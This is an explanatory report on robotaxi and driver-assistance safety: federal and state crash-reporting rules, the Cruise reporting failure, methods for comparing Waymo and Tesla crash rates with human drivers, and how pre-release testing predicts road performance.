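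Consumer Reports (2026) supported the renewal but wanted companies to disclose more and to look harder for crashes. A manufacturer has to report a crash only once it has notice of it, so one that does not collect crash data from its cars may learn of a crash late, as Ford did in San Antonio and Philadelphia, or never have to report it. Consumer Reports proposed that any manufacturer technically able to monitor its vehicles be required to find and report their crashes. NHTSA answered that notice already includes information from any source, but that does not prevent a company from choosing not to look.

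NHTSA received 14 comments, four of them from one person, and most supported an extension. In May 2026 it said it would keep the order unchanged and seek approval for another three years. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give both sides another chance to argue for changes. The order itself requires reporting until April 2028.

### What the reports leave out

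Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. A company with 50 reported crashes may be safer than one with 10 if its fleet drove many more miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports. NHTSA declined because it uses the order as an early warning of defects and can request mileage during an investigation. That is a reasonable way to investigate defects, but it leaves the public without the mileage data needed to calculate crash rates. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily reports its driverless mileage.

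The reports also need cleaning before anyone counts them. Axios notes that IIHS researchers discarded about a quarter of the reported automated-vehicle crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or were not true crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies have sometimes listed Level 2 systems as ADS and ADS as Level 2. NHTSA publishes companies' answers largely as they submit them, and the first report on a crash may be incomplete.

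The number of Level 2 crashes a manufacturer reports depends heavily on how many it can find out about. Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes in a year. One receives detailed data from its cars and learns of 95, while the other relies on complaints and learns of 20. The first would appear almost five times as dangerous. A low count can therefore reflect poor monitoring, and a rule that counts only known crashes gives manufacturers little reason to improve their monitoring.

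*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes deaths in which Tesla's systems were reportedly engaged. "Engaged" covers the 30 seconds before a crash, so it does not establish that the system was in control at the moment of impact. Judging the software's role would require knowing whether the driver or the system was steering and braking, and when.

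That information would normally appear in the narrative, the free-text account of what happened. However, companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. NHTSA withholds the text while its lawyers consider a properly filed request. After Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it redacted the narratives of its robotaxi crash reports. The reports still showed the month, the place and the type of object struck, but not the sequence of events. Tesla has also redacted reports on its driver assistance. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla withheld the reasons two of its cars were stationary in live traffic lanes before fatal crashes.

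Federal law stops NHTSA from releasing companies' trade secrets, even to state governments, but NHTSA instructs companies to redact only the specific words that need protection. Waymo publishes narratives of its robotaxi crashes, which suggests that a company can describe a collision without revealing how its software works. Consumer Reports argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential.

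The order does not cover dangerous driving that doesn't lead to a crash. The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin hit nobody, so the order did not require Waymo to report it. NHTSA rejected proposals to include near misses because of the extra work for companies, and it relies on complaints and news coverage to find them. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,228 US adults in January 2026, 89% thought companies should have to report collisions and other incidents that jeopardise safety. A workable rule on near misses would need a precise trigger, such as illegally passing a stopped school bus, because companies could interpret "near miss" very differently.

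### California and Europe

California collects some of the information that the federal order leaves out. Companies testing automated vehicles there must tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 10 days about any collision that causes injury, death or property damage of any amount. In California, a company would have to report the collision in which the van did $600 of damage to a driverless taxi. Such reports help researchers find minor collisions, but they include bumps that human drivers would seldom report to the police.

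For about a decade, California also required annual reports on disengagements during testing. A disengagement is a switch out of automated mode because the automation failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. Companies also reported the miles they drove, so anyone could calculate miles per disengagement, but this figure was a poor measure of safety. A company could improve it by testing on easy streets or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, and waiting longer could make the tests more dangerous. In 2025 the DMV moved to replace these counts with reports on more specific events, such as system failures and vehicles that become stuck.

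A California law that took effect in July 2026 adds a way to report some dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. If a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law, a police officer can issue a notice to its manufacturer, which must pass the notice to the DMV. The officer has to see the violation or learn of it. NHTSA and the carmakers' alliance both want to avoid having different rules in different states, but replacing California's rules with the present federal order would mean losing reports of minor collisions and of some dangerous driving.

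In Europe, manufacturers need approval from a national authority before selling a type of vehicle. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers Level 2 systems, requires them to notify that authority of any "safety-critical occurrence" they become aware of if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. They must do so "as soon as practical", whereas the US order sets a deadline in days. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants NHTSA to adopt the five-second limit.

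At 60 mph, a car travels 440 feet in five seconds and half a mile in 30. A 30-second reporting window brings in crashes unrelated to the automation, but a five-second window can miss a driver who takes over from a failing system and loses control eight seconds later. NHTSA kept 30 seconds to allow for the handover of control and for drivers who are unsure whether they or the system are driving. This is the better choice for an early-warning system, because investigators can set aside irrelevant reports but cannot examine unreported crashes. European reporting does not necessarily give the public more information than US reporting. Popa describes the Dutch authorities' file on Tesla's driver assistance as sealed.

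### How Cruise misled regulators

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman as she crossed a street in central San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi was designed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, so it moved off again with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph before making its final stop. She survived with serious injuries.

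The taxi had very little time to react before the first collision, but it had already stopped when its software made the decision that led to the dragging. A regulator judging whether Cruise's other cars were safe would need to know about that decision, because the same software could repeat it.

Cruise's senior managers knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to examine its response. That day Cruise employees met officials from NHTSA, the California DMV and other agencies. The employees planned to play the full video instead of describing the crash themselves. In several meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and the employees did not describe the dragging. Cruise focused on the Nissan in its account to journalists, and showed some of them a video that ended before the taxi moved off again.

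Cruise also had to file a written report under the Standing General Order, which then allowed one day for a crash of this severity. The narrative in its report described the taxi hitting the woman but omitted the dragging, as did the narrative in the ten-day update. The form's other fields could correctly record a driverless car, a struck pedestrian and a serious injury without revealing that the car had driven on. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential, including the narrative, so redaction can hide such a fact from the public even when the company has reported it to NHTSA.

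The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and did not receive the full video until 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the full video on 3 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless vehicles, citing an unreasonable risk to the public and the company's misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to correct how the software responded after a collision.

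Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators, but blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude towards them. In the federal criminal case, however, Cruise admitted in November 2024 that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it meets certain conditions. Cruise had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. NHTSA also required Cruise to submit a plan for complying with the reporting order and to provide extra information about its operations.

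The payments came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer run driverless taxis in its home city. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

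## Comparing crash rates with human drivers

To compare a driverless fleet with human drivers, researchers calculate a crash rate for each and then the ratio of the two:

Rate ratio = (fleet's crashes ÷ fleet's miles) ÷ (human drivers' crashes ÷ human drivers' miles)

A ratio of 1 means the fleet crashes as often per mile as human drivers do, and a ratio of 0.25 means it crashes 75% less often. A poor choice of any of the four numbers used to calculate the ratio can make a safe fleet look dangerous, or the reverse.

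### Choosing an outcome and counting crashes

Minor collisions are so common that they are the quickest outcome to study, but they are also the hardest to compare because companies report bumps that a human driver would never report to the police. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles and objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Police record nearly all deaths, but deaths are so rare that even a large fleet may have too few to compare. Researchers therefore often concentrate on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

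*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study of driverless crashes between July 2021 and December 2024, shows how much the comparison depends on which crashes are counted. The researchers read the narrative of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, leaving aside the cost of damaged sensors. They answered "yes" for 25 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, "maybe" for 39 and "no" for 308. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that time. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

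| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The study's own result is the 68% reduction. Dividing its other counts by the same mileage gives the other two figures. Counting all 372 crashes is unfair to Waymo, because the human figure leaves out unreported crashes. The researchers included the "maybe" cases to be cautious. Their judgements were subjective, but they checked them against federal reports from all companies, which mentioned police involvement in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest. The researchers therefore probably counted more of Waymo's crashes than people would have reported.

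Injury counts have a different bias. A human-driven car always has someone in it, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in these crashes were empty. Only property was damaged in 81% of the crashes of empty cars, compared with 55% of the crashes of occupied cars. Part of Waymo's lower injury rate therefore comes from having fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen about as much as crashes with injuries. Both outcomes are therefore worth examining.

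### Building the human benchmark

When a company does not publish its mileage, researchers can still compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that files federal reports. This comparison cannot show how often a fleet crashes. If half of a company's crashes are rear-end collisions, it may have many rear-end collisions or very few crashes of other kinds.

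Researchers calculate human drivers' crash rates using crash counts from state police records and mileage from government traffic estimates. They then have to adjust both to match the kind of driving the automated fleet does. Waymo's published comparisons cover ordinary streets, so the human figures have to exclude freeway crashes and miles.

The human and automated crash rates also have to use the same unit. In 2022, US police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with the rate for crashed vehicles. Compared with the rate for crashes, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would look almost 80% worse.

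Crash rates also vary within a city. Waymo divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by how much its own cars drive there. In their IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, which for San Francisco included Oakland and surrounding places. Their human rate for San Francisco was 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The two rates also cover different years, and only Waymo's is corrected for unreported crashes, but the correction explains less than half of the gap. Both studies found that Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was lower than that of human drivers, by 76% in the IIHS study and 90% in Waymo's own.

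That correction relies on NHTSA's estimate that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police. If police recorded 680 injury crashes, researchers would divide by 0.68 to estimate a true total of 1,000. Across all its cities, Waymo's corrected benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. The rate for its own cars is 0.67, which is 82% lower. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and Waymo's rate about 74% lower. Waymo's cars therefore have the lower rate even if the national estimate does not suit every city. Waymo makes no correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

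### A worked example

The IIHS counts are convenient for following the calculation from start to finish.

1. Waymo's rate is 64 crashes ÷ 49.957 million miles = 1.28 per million miles.
2. The human rate is 901,525 crashed vehicles ÷ 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles.
3. The ratio is 1.28 ÷ 4.06 = 0.32, a reduction of 68%.

Waymo might have had 55 or 75 crashes in the same miles with slightly different luck. The Poisson distribution describes this kind of variation in counts of rare, independent events. A 95% Poisson interval runs from the average at which 64 or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time to the average at which 64 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For a count of k, the limits are:

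Lower limit = ½ χ²(0.025; 2k)

Upper limit = ½ χ²(0.975; 2k + 2)

Here χ² is the value of the chi-squared distribution at the given probability and degrees of freedom, which a spreadsheet can calculate. For 64 crashes, the limits are 49.3 and 81.7. Dividing by the miles driven gives 0.99 and 1.64 crashes per million miles, and dividing those by the human rate of 4.06 gives ratios of 0.24 and 0.40. The published interval is almost the same, at 0.25 to 0.40. Random variation in the human rate hardly matters, because that rate is based on 900,000 crashes.

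Waymo's crash rate was between 60% and 76% lower than the human benchmark, allowing only for chance. The interval does not account for a poorly matched benchmark or a wrong judgement about which crashes people would report.

A small sample produces a much wider interval. In Austin, Waymo had two crashes in 555,000 miles, which put its rate 3% above the human one. The limits for a count of two are 0.24 and 7.2, so Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from about one-eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. The Austin figure is therefore not evidence that Waymo drove better or worse than humans there.

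### How many miles a claim needs

A fleet that has never killed anyone may still have a high death rate if it has not driven far. If its true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn = −ln(0.05), or about 3. After n miles without a death, we can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which a fleet would have to drive without a death before its owner could claim, with 95% confidence, to match human drivers' death rate. A hundred cars travelling at 25 mph day and night would take more than 12 years to drive that far. If there were one death, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

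Proving a modest improvement takes far longer. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), the RAND Corporation, the two researchers' employer, estimated that proving a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would be expected to cause about 54.5 deaths and a system 20% safer about 43.6, a difference of 10.9. The standard deviation of a count of 43.6 due to chance is its square root, 6.6, and a one-sided 95% test needs a difference of 1.645 standard deviations, which is also 10.9. *Automated Driving System Safety* criticizes this method for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This criticism matters more for a fleet with two deaths than for one with 44.

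These calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a mailing-list exchange quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). A company that changes its software every few weeks is testing a series of slightly different versions. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety before release by test-driving alone.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just under 275 million. It still cannot claim a lower death rate than human drivers on that basis, because the 275 million figure applies only to a record without deaths, and Waymo does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category. The company acknowledges that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

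The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo, because it covers all roads and counts people killed instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on ordinary streets in Waymo's cities. At that rate, human-driven vehicles would be in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. One fatal crash over that distance would be significantly better than the human rate, but three could easily be luck.

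### What Waymo's studies found

Waymo has driven enough miles to support claims about injuries. Its researchers have repeated a similar comparison with human drivers as the fleet has grown. At 7.1 million miles, they found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury than the human benchmark.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano et al., 2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) used Waymo's federal crash reports to compare its crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with the location-weighted benchmark. Of the 11 crash types studied, collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction.

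Waymo's latest figures use the same method for 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The 95% reduction is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, which implies that it had about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. The Poisson limits for a count of three are 0.6 and 8.8, so the reduction is somewhere between 85% and 99%, which is a large effect even at the lower limit.

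The figures for single cities need more care. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta because it had none there, but it had driven only 8.6 million miles in the city. Human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance, and a fleet no better than the average driver would have had a 15% chance of having none. Waymo also had none in Los Angeles, where the benchmark implies about ten, so luck is not a plausible explanation there.

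The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a different measure, third-party liability claims, in which other people seek compensation for harm they say the insured vehicle caused to them or their property. These claims therefore reflect responsibility better than a count of all crashes, and they do not depend on police reports. The first study covered 3.8 million miles and used claims against human drivers in the same postcode areas as its benchmark. Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than the benchmark and no injury claims.

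The second study covered 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), it found that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with the newest human-driven cars, which have more safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles alone do not explain Waymo's advantage.

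### Reasons for doubt

Waymo's employees wrote or helped to write most of this research, and the company has an interest in the result. However, it publishes the identification numbers of the crashes it counts, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. The IIHS study used a different method and also found a large reduction. It still relied on Waymo's mileage figures, and Teoh and Kidd had worked with the company's researchers on a checklist for such studies. But the mileage would have to be badly wrong to reverse the finding, because Waymo's 64 crashes would match the human rate only if its cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of the 50 million it reported.

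The choice of which human drivers to compare against is more open to disagreement. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human standard "way too low", and the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo answers that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Taxi and ride-hail drivers would be another natural comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human Uber drivers in San Francisco as a benchmark, but at the time Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles from its pilot service in the city.

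A city that wants to know whether robotaxis would reduce injuries can reasonably compare them with the average driver, although a comparison with the drivers they actually replace would be better. Judging one car's behaviour outside a school, as in Santa Monica, instead requires asking what a careful driver would have done.

Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has mapped in advance. The location-weighted benchmark partly addresses this by comparing the cars with people driving in the same areas. But it cannot match every condition, such as time of day, because the human mileage data Waymo uses are not broken down by hour. People crash more per mile late at night, so if Waymo drives a larger share of its miles at night than people do, the benchmark understates the human crash rate for Waymo's mix of hours. The results also cannot be extended to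 snow, which Waymo's cities seldom have, or to freeways, which the comparison excludes.

Averages can hide a problem in one kind of crash. Waymo had 9 head-on collisions with an airbag deployment, compared with 13 expected from the benchmark, a difference too small to rule out chance. Rear-end collisions account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In the IIHS study, other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did with human-driven cars, but the interval for that ratio, 0.35 to 1.03, includes 1, which would mean no difference. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human-driven cars did.

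A new software release could also introduce a fault without visibly changing the long-term average. Waymo (2026) had reported about 220 million miles by the end of March, and it drove roughly 50 million more in the next three months. At that mileage and its usual crash rate, it would have about one serious crash every six months. If a release doubled that rate, it could take several quarters to distinguish the change from bad luck. Injury crashes of any severity would give an earlier warning, since Waymo has about 34 a quarter. Waymo combines data from different releases because splitting it would weaken the statistics, but it evaluates each new release separately before using it. Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone, such as passing stopped school buses.

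A crash rate per mile does not include the effect of extra traffic. If robotaxis drive two miles for every mile of human driving they replace, because they are empty half the time, an 82% reduction per mile becomes a 64% reduction overall. They would need to drive more than five miles for every human mile replaced to cancel the benefit. Robotaxi trips that people would not otherwise have made by car add some risk without replacing any human driving.

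### Tesla's safety claims

Tesla has advertised its Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to a newsletter article critical of the company, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). US senators wanted proof of a similar claim in June 2026, according to *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (Carscoops, 2026). These claims are much weaker evidence than Waymo's studies, even if Tesla has counted its collisions correctly.

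Crash rates are hard to compare partly because crash definitions differ. Tesla counts a collision as major if airbags or similar restraints deploy, whereas most statistics on human drivers start with police reports. On Waymo's streets, human-driven cars have about four police-reported crashes per million miles, but only about one in which their own airbags deploy. Comparing a company's airbag crashes with all police-reported human crashes would therefore make a system that was only as safe as the average human driver look almost four times as safe. A company would also attribute fewer crashes to its system if it used a shorter time window than the federal order's 30 seconds.

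The mix of roads can have a similar effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that cars crash once per million miles on motorways and three times per million on other roads, whoever is driving. People who do 30% of their driving on motorways would have 2.4 crashes per million miles. A system that does 58% of its driving there would have 1.84, which is 23% fewer, without being any safer on either kind of road. According to Motorhead, 58% of the FSD miles in Tesla's October 2026 report were on motorways.

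Teslas are also newer than the average car, but this would explain only a small part of the ninefold difference. As a rough guide, the results of the second Swiss Re study imply that the newest human-driven cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than cars in general.

The most serious problem with comparing FSD's crash rate to that of human drivers is that a driver supervises the software, so the rate reflects both. If the driver prevents 99 of every 100 crashes the software would otherwise cause, only one appears in the statistics. A low rate might justify using FSD with an attentive driver, but it is no evidence that the car could drive safely alone. A better test of FSD's benefit would compare crash rates for the same car models on the same kinds of road with the system on and off.

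Tesla's critics also have to account for the types of road its cars are driven on. Motorhead counts 414 airbag crashes on non-motorway roads in Teslas using driver assistance between January and September 2026, up 186% on a year earlier. On motorways it counts 536, up 160%. The article argues that crashes have grown faster than miles. But the share of FSD's miles on non-motorway roads rose from 36% to 42% between Tesla's November 2025 and October 2026 reports. That shift could raise the overall crash rate even if the software had not become worse on any type of road. Separate crash rates for each type of road would help show whether it had.

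Tesla's robotaxis sometimes operate without anyone supervising from inside the car, and the public figures allow only a rough upper limit on their crash rate in that mode. In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI told investors that the fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). If "notable" means serious enough to report to the police, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 7.9 crashes per million miles, almost twice the human rate of 4.06 in the IIHS study. Average human drivers would have about a 21% chance of covering the same distance without such a crash.

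Tesla would need about 740,000 miles without a police-reportable crash to show that its robotaxis do not exceed that human rate. If "notable" means a serious injury, it would need about 14 million miles, using Waymo's benchmark. Calculating a crash rate would require crashes and miles from the same period and with the same kind of supervision. The 380,000 miles cover only unsupervised driving, while Tesla's federal crash reports also include robotaxis with an employee aboard.

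## Testing before release, and why the road gives different results

A crash rate describes software that has already been on the road, so before release developers have to rely on tests. They usually begin with the cheapest and safest tests and move towards real traffic.

### From recorded drives to public roads

Testing often starts with a replay. Engineers feed the sensor data from an earlier drive into the new software and check, for example, whether it detects a cyclist that the previous version missed. They can also compare the path the software plans with the path the human driver took. A common measure is average displacement error, the mean distance between the two paths at T moments:

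Average displacement error = (1 ÷ T) × Σ (distance between planned and recorded positions)

Scoring software by the distance between its planned positions and a human driver's recorded ones can penalise safe driving. Suppose the human driver moved out to pass a cyclist. Software that waits behind the cyclist is safe, but its planned position may soon be 10 metres from the recorded one. Software that copies the driver's path but passes a metre closer might hit the handlebars, yet its error would be only one metre.

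A replay also cannot show the consequences of a decision. If the software steers 20 centimetres too far to the left, the next image still comes from where the recorded car was. Researchers call this kind of test open-loop. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of ways to refine driving software, treats replay scores as supporting evidence only, because they cannot measure how errors build up, how road users affect one another or whether a car recovers from a mistake.

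In a simulator, the software's commands move a virtual car, so each decision changes the next scene. Engineers can run this closed-loop test thousands of times with small changes, such as to the speed of a child who runs into the road, without endangering anyone. Simulation is good at finding bad decisions, but a pass is weaker evidence than a failure because it only shows that the software can cope with the simulator's version of rain, brakes and other drivers.

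On a closed course, engineers test a real car against dummies, cones and other props. They can check whether the car stops as quickly as the simulator predicted, and they can stage a lane closure at freeway speed without endangering a road crew. But each run takes time to set up, so engineers can test far fewer scenarios on a course than in a simulator, and someone still has to think of each one.

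Driving on public roads with a test driver exposes the software to situations that nobody thought of, but a test programme may cover too few miles to encounter the rare ones. If a dangerous situation comes up once in every 10 million miles, a programme of 1 million miles has only about a 10% chance of encountering it. Waymo's driverless fleet covers roughly 50 million miles a quarter, so it would encounter that situation about five times a quarter.

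Companies have often judged progress at this stage by counting disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the software. They can reduce the count by choosing easy streets, and it gives every takeover the same weight. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles. The first has five disengagements, and each one prevents a crash. The second has 50, but only one prevents a crash and the rest come from nervous drivers. The first company appears ten times better, although its software would have crashed five times as often without the drivers. It would be more useful to rerun each takeover in a simulator without the driver's intervention and count the collisions, although the result would depend on how realistically the simulated road users behaved.

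Finally, the company releases the service in stages. It might begin with employees as passengers on a limited set of streets, then add members of the public, longer hours and worse weather. Waymo's expansion into new cities includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). A staged release gives the first direct evidence of how the car drives with nobody ready to correct it. However, companies tend to choose easier streets first, so good early results may not carry over to the rest of a city. A platform running an A/B test on a feed, by contrast, picks its users at random. A fleet of 20 cars also cannot show what happens when 800 need help at once.

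### The safety case

Each kind of test leaves something out, so developers combine the results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the US standards organisation UL, lists what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover but does not prescribe particular tests or a passing score. The developer breaks each broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support them, and an independent assessor looks for gaps. After release, the developer has to keep checking whether the claims remain true.

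ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a brake controller that stops responding. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where they could occur, and how easily the driver or others could avoid them. The rating determines how rigorously engineers must design and test the parts involved.

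ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. In the Uber crash in Tempe, for example, the sensors reported no faults, but the software predicted the wrong path. Developers following the standard look for conditions that the design handles badly, including foreseeable misuse, and try to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

A developer might break down the claim "the car does not drive in closed freeway lanes" as follows.

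| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Planned closures reach the car's map before they begin | A comparison of road agencies' notices with map updates |
| The car recognises the signs and cones that mark a closure | Replays of recorded closures from every city, by day, at night and in rain |
| The car stays out even when it has another hazard to avoid | Simulations that combine a closure with debris, slow traffic or a merging lorry |
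| A car that enters by mistake slows down and leaves safely | Closed-course runs at freeway speed |
| A broken camera or computer does not remove these protections | Tests in which engineers disable parts on purpose |
| The claim remains true in service | Entries into closed lanes per million freeway miles, with a limit at which the company stops freeway driving |

Disabling parts on purpose is typical of testing under ISO 26262. The replays, simulations and closed-course runs fall mainly under ISO 21448, because they test a car in which everything works.

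This format makes assumptions easier to challenge, because an assessor can ask for the evidence behind each line. But the developer writes the argument and usually runs the tests, and the table will omit any hazard that nobody has thought of. The argument also applies only to one version of the software in one operational design domain, so the developer has to revisit it whenever either changes.

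### How well test scores predict driving

Researchers have measured how well replay scores predict simulator results. They have much less evidence on how well replay scores or simulator results predict driving on real roads.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published scores from NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, and Bench2Drive, which tests systems in a simulator. Eight systems had complete results on both. The study used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank systems in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The overall scores had a correlation of 0.90. The correlation with the simulator score was 0.83 for NAVSIM's measure of a car's progress along its route, but only 0.45 for its collision measure.

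These figures are imprecise because they come from only eight systems. A rough 95% interval is 0.5 to 0.98 for the overall score and −0.4 to 0.9 for the collision measure, so the collision measure may have no predictive value. One possible reason is that some measures saturate, a problem that the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes. If nearly every system avoids nearly every collision on the benchmark, their scores are too close together to rank them. Bench2Drive also penalises slow driving, so a cautious system can fall in its ranking without crashing more often.

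*DriveE2E* (2025) tested five research systems by replay and in simulation. One system had the smallest replay error, an average of 0.89 metres, but another drove best in simulation, successfully completing 47% of its drives. The system with the largest replay error also drove worst in simulation. Replay scores may therefore be useful for rejecting a bad system but unreliable for choosing between two good ones.

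Part of the problem is that an average treats all errors alike, although a planned path that is 30 centimetres off matters much more beside a cyclist than on an empty road. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gave more weight to errors made when the software was uncertain, which happens more often in difficult or unusual situations. This raised the correlation with driving results by 13% in the CARLA simulator. A real-world test also took place, but it used a small-scale platform instead of full-size cars in traffic.

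*Sim2Val* (2025) used data from a full-size automated vehicle on real roads. The researchers took events such as junctions, bends and stops, replayed the first two seconds of each and let a simulator continue for eight more. They compared the simulated car with the real one on measures such as how well it kept to the centre of its lane and how far it was from the nearest road user. The simulated and real results were highly correlated.

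A developer can use such a correlation to get more information from each road test. If simulated and real results have a correlation of ρ, and the developer runs enough simulations to know their average precisely, the variance of the road estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value. With a correlation of 0.8, that factor is 0.36, so 360 road tests would give the same precision as 1,000 without simulation. But a correlation measured on ordinary junctions and bends may not hold for a flooded road, and eight seconds is too short to show a traffic jam developing.

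An overall correlation between simulated and real results does not show why a simulator is wrong. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of studies comparing simulation with reality, looks separately at the scene, the sensors and the control of the car. A simulator might reproduce braking accurately but generate camera images that are too clean. Engineers who compare only the number of collisions could miss this error, because a second error can offset its effect on the count.

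Other road users are especially hard to simulate. In many tests they follow the paths they took in a recording. If the new software brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the vehicle behind may hit it, and the test will count a crash that a real driver would probably have avoided. Programming simulated drivers to react can create the opposite error. If they always give way, software that forces its way into a lane will pass the test, even though a real driver might not slow down. Engineers can check for this by comparing how often simulated and real drivers give way in the same situation, and how quickly they brake.

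### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo described what happened in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the form manufacturers use to notify the agency of a defect. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The flood swept it into a creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

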